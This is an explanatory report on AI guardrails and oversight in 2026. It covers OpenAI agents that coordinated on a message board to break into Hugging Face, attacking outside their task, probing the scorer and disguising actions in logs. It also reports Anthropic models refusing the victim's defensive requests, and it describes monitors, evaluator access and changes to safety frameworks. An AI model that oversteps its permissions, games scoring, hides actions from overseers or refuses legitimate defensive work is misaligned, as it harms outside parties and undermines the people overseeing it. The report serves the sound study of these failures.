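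OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents divided up the work, gave each other assignments and took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part.

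The two investigations differ somewhat on the models' motive. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had gone to Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Many had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. The agents attacked another company because of this check, which did not exist. In its August report, OpenAI accepts much of this account.

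Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. OpenAI also blames training that had rewarded some forms of cheating, and thinks teaching models to work in teams led them to communicate where they were not supposed to.

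OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents combined flaws that nobody had known about. The company had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It had treated testing as less risky than its own staff's use of models. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when given ChatGPT's instructions and software. A hundredfold reduction in the 700 attackers would still leave about seven, and a single agent started the main message board.

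Guardrails also hindered the defence. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models against the intrusion, but the models refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model instead. This is one of the clearest examples of the harm a false positive can do, because the requests came from the victim of an ongoing attack.

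### OpenAI's pause and new monitoring

After tracing the attack to its own agents, OpenAI paused the use of its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and shut down the internal model that had led the attack.

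The new monitoring system, which OpenAI described in August, has several stages. Small classifiers examine the model's internal activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These check the agent's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised access, theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. The company requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing.

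The alert target and the 30 minutes that staff then have to rule out a false alarm add up to an hour, whereas OpenAI's alert came about eight days after the break-in began. However, the target applies only to activity that the monitors detect.

OpenAI reports that if its current monitors had been running in July, they would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but somewhat circular, because the company tuned these monitors during the investigation to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. A fairer test would use a kind of misbehaviour that the people tuning the monitors had not seen.

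CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood, examined the older system between 21 July and 11 August. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their findings do not show how well the expanded version works.

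### What outside evaluators can see and publish

OpenAI gave outside investigators unusual access to study the Hugging Face break-in, but it set the terms. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand full transcripts. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators could usually say where it had done so, and they stated that, except where noted, nothing important to their conclusions was missing.

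This was already more freedom than METR had in June, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting report before publication. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further and accept embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like an employee's.

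Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees may talk to the METR staff as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thought the redactions were justified.

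METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's, using the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and in press reports.

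| Arrangement | What the evaluator examines | Access | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Models, risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with tools like those of Anthropic's own risk staff | No approval needed; redactions only in set categories, on which METR can comment |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, data and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential material, and Apollo may explain the effect on its conclusions |
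| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Agreed records and versions of the model from that run | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, documents and researchers | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

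Anthropic's agreement covers the company's conduct as well as its models. OpenAI's four agreements each cover a technical question, and Mowshowitz points out that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This matters because one of the main failures in July was that a warning did not reach the people who needed it. An evaluator who studies only a training run would probably miss this kind of problem.

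The terms for talking to staff are also different. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. An employee who is not on an approved list can approach Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee might therefore decide that reporting a superior's mistake is too risky.

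Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI's power to approve individual assessors in many cases. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of this criticism.

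One reason to limit access is that evaluators who work at several companies could carry secrets from one to another. Another is that details of a monitoring system would help anyone trying to defeat it. Evaluators can also study a narrow subject in more depth. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, and Apollo has four months, compared with six days in the summer.

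The weakness of broad access is the amount of material reviewers must read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs accepts Anthropic's comparison of METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but says it counts against the company because banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice behind them, while METR's six people will spend much of their time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic's terms are clearly better on publication and scope, but how much METR finds will depend on how many people it can send.

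### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the beginning of October 2026, after promising embedded evaluators but before reaching agreements with them, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the METR investigation.

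The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that the only reason OpenAI gave, verbally, was how Korbak had communicated with METR. Nobody explained which communications were at fault, and talking to METR was part of the job. Korbak believed the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni denied leaking OpenAI's intellectual property and said the company had complained of too much contact with outside safety organisations.

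OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, referred to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. The company denied that it had fired them, or had ever fired anyone, for raising safety concerns. It gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

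The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right. A company could have good reasons to dismiss someone who mishandled secrets and to keep those reasons private, but it could also stay silent after using a vague accusation to remove critics. In both accounts, the dispute involved how information was handled. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

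That may be enough to discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, whether or not the accusation is true. If staff do not know what the three did wrong, they cannot tell which conversations are safe, and the cautious choice is to say less. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

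Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did sign an agreement with METR six weeks later, which kept the channel open. But the list of approved staff and the limits on using what employees say made it narrower than the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Korbak called this a quiet retreat from that promise. OpenAI's rules at least specify whom staff may talk to, which is part of what the letter requested.

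### Unnoticed failures and uncertain causes

Post-mortems cover only failures that somebody noticed, so they overrepresent obvious ones. Suppose a company has 10 obvious failures, each with a 90% chance of discovery, and 100 subtle ones, each with a 5% chance. On average, it will discover nine obvious failures and five subtle ones. If it investigates them all, nearly two-thirds of its post-mortems will be about obvious failures, which make up only 9% of all its failures.

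All three cases were easy to notice. ChatGPT's users could see the flattery, Grok posted its images in public, and the agents broke into a company that had its own security team. The message board, which harmed nobody outside OpenAI at first, lasted for weeks. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. Laws that require companies to report serious incidents can bring more such cases to light, but only those the companies have found.

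Detection times are misleading for the same reason. The delays in these cases ranged from almost none to several weeks. Undiscovered failures have no recorded delay, so an average from post-mortems makes detection look faster than it is.

Investigators usually have to infer the cause of a failure, even when they have a good record of events. OpenAI called its explanation of the GPT-4o update an early assessment and did not say how much each change had contributed. In the Hugging Face case, the agents with impossible tasks were also likely to keep working longest, so it is hard to know whether they attacked because the tasks were impossible or because they had so much time to try things. Hindsight can also make warnings look much more important than they did at the time.

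The records may be incomplete or false. Wijk and colleagues had too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also found that OpenAI's agents had learned to disguise some of their actions as others in the logs. About 7% of the transcripts they checked contained small alterations of this kind. They acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this concern had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

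METR has since set out what a fuller investigation would need. According to The Decoder, investigators should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. They could also test a suspected cause directly by removing parts of the training data and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Such an investigation would take much longer than six days, so METR suggests that a narrower one could first establish the basic facts for the public while the search for causes continues.

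## Public consultations and surveys

Several developers have asked the public where guardrails should be, which they cannot determine by investigating why one failed. They have had people write rules for a model, rank its possible answers to sensitive requests, or discuss how much it should do without permission.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic ran an early experiment in public consultation in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which develops ways for the public to influence AI. Anthropic was already training Claude with a constitution, a list of principles. During training, a model judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and those judgements shape its later behaviour. The experiment replaced Anthropic's principles with the public's.

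For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They could not match the sample by race, because the survey company did not track it. They also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, after a pilot without this filter produced poor data.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. The researchers supplied 21 example statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's rules. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

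After moderation, 275 statements remained. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive material, along with proposals that this kind of training could not carry out, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity. They then took the statements with the broadest support until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

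About half the concepts in the public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. More than half of its principles described behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's focused more on behaviour to avoid.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models scored almost equally in mathematics and general knowledge, and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability.

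The two models also refused different questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with Anthropic's rules refused to answer, which was a false positive. The model with the public's rules explained why scientists accept that the landing was real, but it declined more often to give opinions on politics. The public's rules therefore shifted some refusals from disputed facts to matters of opinion.

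The researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so the experiment cannot show how much the results would vary if it were repeated. They also did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle. A bigger gap for guardrails is that participants voted on each principle separately. Most disputes over guardrails are conflicts between two good principles, such as being helpful and preventing harm, and the experiment left those to the model.

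### How group-aware consensus works

In a simple vote, a large group can outvote a small one every time. To limit this, Huang and colleagues ranked statements by group-aware consensus (GAC). Polis first sorts participants into opinion groups, whose members tend to vote alike. It then estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement s and multiplies the shares together:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

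Suppose that 800 people belong to one group and 200 to another, and that they vote on two rules.

| Rule | Agreement in the larger group | Agreement in the smaller group | Agreement overall | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 78% | 0.56 |
| B | 95% | 30% | 82% | 0.29 |

Both rules would win a majority, and B would win more votes. But A scores much higher on GAC, because most of the smaller group does not support B.

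*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the collective process is still a kind of majority rule. This is hardly true of the two opinion groups that Polis found in the experiment. The lowest score among the rules included in the constitution was 0.723, which requires about 85% agreement in both groups, or 72% in one if the other is unanimous. The objection is stronger for minorities too small or scattered to form an opinion group. If a tenth of each group opposed a rule that everyone else supported, the rule would score 0.81 and pass.

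The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, which explains the measure, warns that scores depend heavily on how the software divides participants into groups. A statement with 80% support in every group scores 0.64 with two groups, 0.51 with three and 0.33 with five. A cut-off from one consultation is therefore of little use in another.

Chance probably also determined which statements near the cut-off were included. Each of the 275 statements received at most about 139 votes on average, roughly 49 of them from the smaller group. With 49 votes, true support of 85% could easily appear as 75% or 95%.

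A high cut-off also favours rules that few people would dispute. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation and took this as a sign of common ground, but they acknowledged that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. Nearly everyone may want an AI to avoid helping criminals, for example, but a developer would still have to decide whether to block a request to find flaws in someone else's software. If the groups split on that question, GAC would discard both groups' answers.

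### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the views of about 1,000 people with the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. OpenAI asked them to judge particular answers rather than general principles. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 invented requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

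A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The average therefore overstates how content the public was with OpenAI's guardrails, because guardrails often apply to these subjects. The ranking model had also learned from human preference data, which may have brought its rankings closer to people's than the written rules alone would have.

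OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the rules and tested whether the changes improved agreement with participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. Only the researcher recognised that people would want a model to detect indirect signs of suicidal intent. But no researcher could read all the responses from a much larger sample.

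The proposals then went to internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The old rule allowed "general" persuasive political content, while the new one allows such content if it is written for a broad audience, whatever topic, politician or party it concerns. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or demographic group to manipulate them. OpenAI treated the new wording as a clarification.

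OpenAI did not adopt two popular proposals that would have loosened its guardrails. Many participants wanted to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI thought the risk of large-scale individual targeting was too great. A large share also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change until it had done more work on safeguards.

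The study's design partly supports OpenAI's caution, because participants judged individual answers without weighing wider effects, such as the safety of children or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot. But OpenAI did not later ask participants whether its final proposals matched what they meant, or whether hearing its reasons would have changed their minds.

In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues looked more closely at those reasons in a follow-up, *CoVal*, which published the criteria participants had written or rated for each request. One request came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Participants generally wanted the model to warn of the legal penalties and challenge the stereotype, but many also preferred a tone that did not scold. Criteria like these can help a developer write a better refusal, whereas a ranking shows only which refusal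 people preferred.

The researchers tested the criteria on new answers with 982 people, most of whom had taken part in the original study. When the criteria favoured one of two answers, a participant preferred the same one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result is modest partly because people disagree with one another. Of the five OpenAI models the researchers scored, an internal version that complied more often with harmful requests scored lowest. This suggests that participants wanted some guardrails, even though they wanted looser rules on politics and erotica.

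### Newer surveys and forums

In 2026, organisers reported results from several consultations about agents, which act for users as well as answering them. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India took part in a forum that Stanford University ran with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants received briefings vetted by academics and nonprofits, questioned experts and talked in small groups. The aim was to learn what people think once they know something about a subject.

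Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks and wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier tasks if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. This is more useful than a yes or no because it identifies a guardrail that would make people more willing to accept the risk. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports the same preferences but does not name any product that Meta changed because of them. Stanford planned another round for 2026 with more companies.

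Anthropic (2026) surveyed far more people in less depth, publishing answers from 51,993 Americans, including people who do not use AI. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. About 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. The national margin of error is 0.6 percentage points, but the published results concern broad hopes, fears and policies, so Anthropic cannot learn from them which biology questions Claude should answer.

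Governments also consult the public. In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about alleged political bias in chatbots, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). The agency, rather than a company, decides what to do with the replies. But because respondents volunteer, the replies may come mainly from organised groups and people with strong views.

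### Is the public the right judge?

The case for asking the public is that a guardrail's position depends on values as well as facts. Suppose that a request has probability q of being harmful, and that a miss is R times as bad as a false positive. Blocking the request has an expected cost of 1 − q, and allowing it has an expected cost of qR. The developer should block it if:

q > 1 / (1 + R)

If letting a harmful request through is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block requests with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Experts can estimate the chance that a request is harmful better than the public can. But setting the ratio between the two errors means weighing, for example, many patients who get no answer against one person who gets help to poison somebody, and no technical test can supply that ratio.

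False positives also affect users most, so users have a claim to be heard. However, the people harmed by false negatives may never have used the model. A survey of users alone would probably favour looser guardrails than a survey of everyone at risk, which is a reason to include people who avoid AI. Huang and colleagues excluded some of these people by screening out anyone unfamiliar with AI.

Critics doubt that these samples represent the public. A fair sample of about 1,000 people can measure opinion across a country to within three percentage points. But a group that makes up 5% of the population would have only 50 members in that sample, giving a margin of error of about 14 points for the group. OpenAI's study spread its participants over nearly 1,000 requests, so only about 17 people judged each one, which is enough to reveal broad patterns but too few to settle a particular case. Recruiting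 more people would fix this, but not the bias from requiring everyone to read English.

Most people cannot judge technical risk. They do not know, for example, which step in growing a virus is hardest, and a developer could not fully explain its biology filter to them without helping attackers. One answer is to consult a smaller group and prepare them better. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after three months of briefings. They would choose three constitutions from those submitted by developers, researchers and the public, while CAISI assessed the risks. Companies would have to train models on one of the three to win federal contracts that required it.

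Three months would not be enough to make council members experts in virology, and whoever wrote the briefings would have a lot of influence. Two years is also a long time to leave rules unchanged, given that Anthropic revised Fable 5's guardrails five times in five months, though CAISI could recall the council early. The plan would work better for setting general principles than for adjusting a classifier. Public judgement is more useful on political persuasion or adult content, which people understand from experience, than on laboratory methods.

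The hardest objection to answer is that the company decides what to ask and what to adopt. Few changes from these consultations have been documented so far.

| Consultation | What the developer is known to have changed |
|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | One experimental model, and later one principle in Claude's constitution |
| OpenAI's collective alignment study | Clarifications to the Model Spec, but not the two popular proposals on tailored political content and erotica |
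| Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents | Meta's summary names no product change |
| Anthropic's survey of Americans | No specific guardrail; Anthropic treats the results as a baseline |

The principle in the first row encouraged respect for disability rights, and Anthropic announced it with Claude 3 in March 2024. In January 2026, the company replaced its constitution with a new document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges feedback from Anthropic staff and external reviewers. The law professor Gilad Abiri complains that it does not mention the public experiment. His *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) argues that publishing rules makes a company transparent but does not give it democratic authority, and that public institutions should determine the principles.

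Abiri also describes the 50% overlap between the constitutions as 50% divergence. That overstates the conflict, because a principle missing from one list may still be compatible with it. Anthropic's rules said little about accessibility, for example, but they did not oppose it. Abiri's main point, that a company free to ignore any answer is asking for advice, does not depend on the figure. Only 15% of Americans trust such companies to make the decision.

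A binding vote would also have risks. It could have required OpenAI to offer tailored political persuasion after brief exercises in which nobody had to consider its effect on an election. A company could answer much of the criticism without a binding vote by saying in advance which rules are open to change, publishing the results, and explaining each refusal to the people it consulted. OpenAI did some of this by releasing its data and giving reasons for declining the two proposals.

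### Ratings, complaints and protests

Informal feedback is usually faster than a consultation. For example, protests over Fable 5's hidden limits led Anthropic to change its policy in a day. Complaints also come from people doing real work, so they reveal false positives that nobody would think to ask about in a survey. Anthropic also invites customers to make more structured complaints by comparing an answer with Claude's constitution and reporting any mismatch (SiliconANGLE, 2026). These reports can't show that a rule in the constitution is itself wrong.

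The people who complain are seldom typical. A security tester whose requests are blocked every day may file 20 reports, while someone a looser filter would harm files none. Thumbs-up ratings come from a wider group but don't include reasons, and training on them helped make GPT-4o flatter its users. In a consultation, organisers can count each person once and ask for their reasons, but the results cover only the cases the organisers chose.

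Developers could combine the two by drawing those cases from complaints. If many users object to the same kind of block, a developer could show a representative sample of people some of the blocked requests, an expert's estimate of how many similar requests are harmful, and the likely damage if a harmful one gets through. Participants would then judge a real boundary while considering both harmless requests that are blocked and harmful ones that are missed. Neither the 2023 votes on principles nor the 2025 rankings allowed this.

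## Comparisons of successive safety frameworks and laws

Developers put some of what they learn from tests, incidents and the public into their safety frameworks, the published policies on which capabilities they test for and which safeguards those capabilities require. A company can change a classifier without telling anyone, but outsiders can compare two versions of its framework and see which promises the company strengthened, reworded or dropped. The text does not show whether the company kept those promises, and outsiders often disagree about whether a change reflects lessons learned or a retreat from earlier commitments.

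### If-then commitments

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI.

The original RSP consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as significantly helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place, such as the ASL-3 protections it later applied to Claude Opus 4. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would pause development and deployment until they were.

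With this design, a company can promise expensive safeguards before anyone agrees on when they will be needed. Anthropic (2026), explaining why it later rewrote the policy, said it had also hoped that its staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and that rivals would copy the policy. It had hoped, too, that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade governments and other companies to act.

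Tying safeguards to capability thresholds works only if tests show when a model has crossed a threshold and the company can build the safeguards in time. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. It therefore committed to act if its models reached the most dangerous levels, but specified little about what it would do.

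### Anthropic's policy from version 1.0 to 3.3

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the policy's versions. The table combines it with Williams and Freund's comparison of the texts.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First if-then commitments, with a pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Six months between rounds of tests instead of three; a broader exception for reckless rivals |
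| 2.1 | March 2025 | A new weapons threshold for help to state programmes; two thresholds for AI research instead of one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No implied promise to pause; Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | A clearer AI research threshold; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
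| 3.2 | April 2026 | A trust that oversees the company can request outside review |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | A revised threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |

When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its safety policy, it also listed the times it had fallen short of the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Tests in one subject were not designed to give the early warning the policy required, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

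Few companies volunteer this kind of information, and the disclosure is good evidence that someone was checking. Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by doubling the testing interval, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. That may be true, but the change also made the rule easier to follow.

In version 2.2, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it first applied the standard to a model. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, and the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, says that staff had understood the standard in different ways, and that stopping skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model's weights was unrealistic in the time available. The change may have matched the standard to what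 was feasible, but outsiders who had relied on the broader reading got less protection than they expected.

### What version 3.0 dropped and added

Anthropic called its old Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. It removed this language in version 3.0. It also now specifies safeguards only for the next level, instead of two levels ahead.

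Anthropic turned some of its former commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. The most important is RAND Security Level 4, a security standard meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguards that are more effective and cost about the same.

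The old policy already included an exception that depended on what rivals did. In version 1.0, it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Williams and Freund conclude that every commitment was therefore conditional in principle. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards than before and will strengthen them if others do so too or if it has a clear lead. If rivals do nothing, both policies could result in the same safeguards, but under the old one Anthropic would have had to announce that it was using the exception.

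The change to the AI research threshold gives critics their best example of a promise removed just as it was about to apply. Under version 2.2, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

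However, Karnofsky says he had been pressing for the rewrite since February 2025, so Anthropic probably did not devise it in response to Opus 4.6. Anthropic had also just published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, although the threshold did not require one. It continued to examine the risk after dropping the specific duty.

Version 3.0 added "high-stakes sabotage" as a category, the risk that a model with access to sensitive systems could manipulate how its successors are trained or used. It dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and all mention of cyber operations. The old policy had listed cyber operations only as a subject under assessment. Anthropic gave no reason in the policy. Within four months, cybersecurity was the main subject of its dispute with the US government over Fable 5. Some of Anthropic's strictest guardrails in 2026 dealt with a danger that its main safety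 policy no longer mentioned, so a framework is an incomplete guide to what a developer blocks.

### Risk Reports, the Roadmap and outside review

To make up for the weaker promises, Anthropic committed to explaining itself more often. It must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones it thinks pose significant additional risk. In a Risk Report, unlike in a system card, Anthropic has to estimate the overall level of risk and explain why it decided to go ahead. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the report if that decision rests partly on how little Anthropic adds to the risk from other companies.

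The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic publicly grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Two of them were to launch "moonshot" research projects on information security and to develop automated red teaming that finds more than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty do. By 2 April, about five weeks after publishing the list, Anthropic had launched the moonshot projects and finished an internal report on data retention. Both goals were easy to meet quickly, since launching a project requires much less than succeeding at it. Anthropic then replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects, which will be a better test.

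Outside review is the weakest of the additions. Version 3.0 requires it only if Anthropic has significantly redacted a report and the model is "highly capable", meaning it can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Williams and Freund objected that Anthropic would be assessing itself until both conditions were met. Version 3.2 partly addressed this objection by letting the Trust request a review at any time and approve the reviewers. Anthropic later decided to give METR staff employee-like access, which went further than the policy required.

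The reports can also support a decision not to pause. In August 2026, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Under the old policy, readers could at least compare such a statement with a rule Anthropic had set in advance. Now they must assess the argument, which takes more expertise and depends on what Anthropic discloses.

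### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, promising a scorecard of each model's risks before and after safeguards. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this scale with two capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it opens a route to such harm that has no ready precedent. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough,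 the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI also narrowed the list of dangers. A listed risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI kept biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. It removed persuasion, saying that it did not fit the criteria and would be handled through product rules and investigations of misuse. The criteria are a coherent way to concentrate on catastrophes, but a slow harm that millions of people experience, such as political manipulation, can fail the last one however large it becomes.

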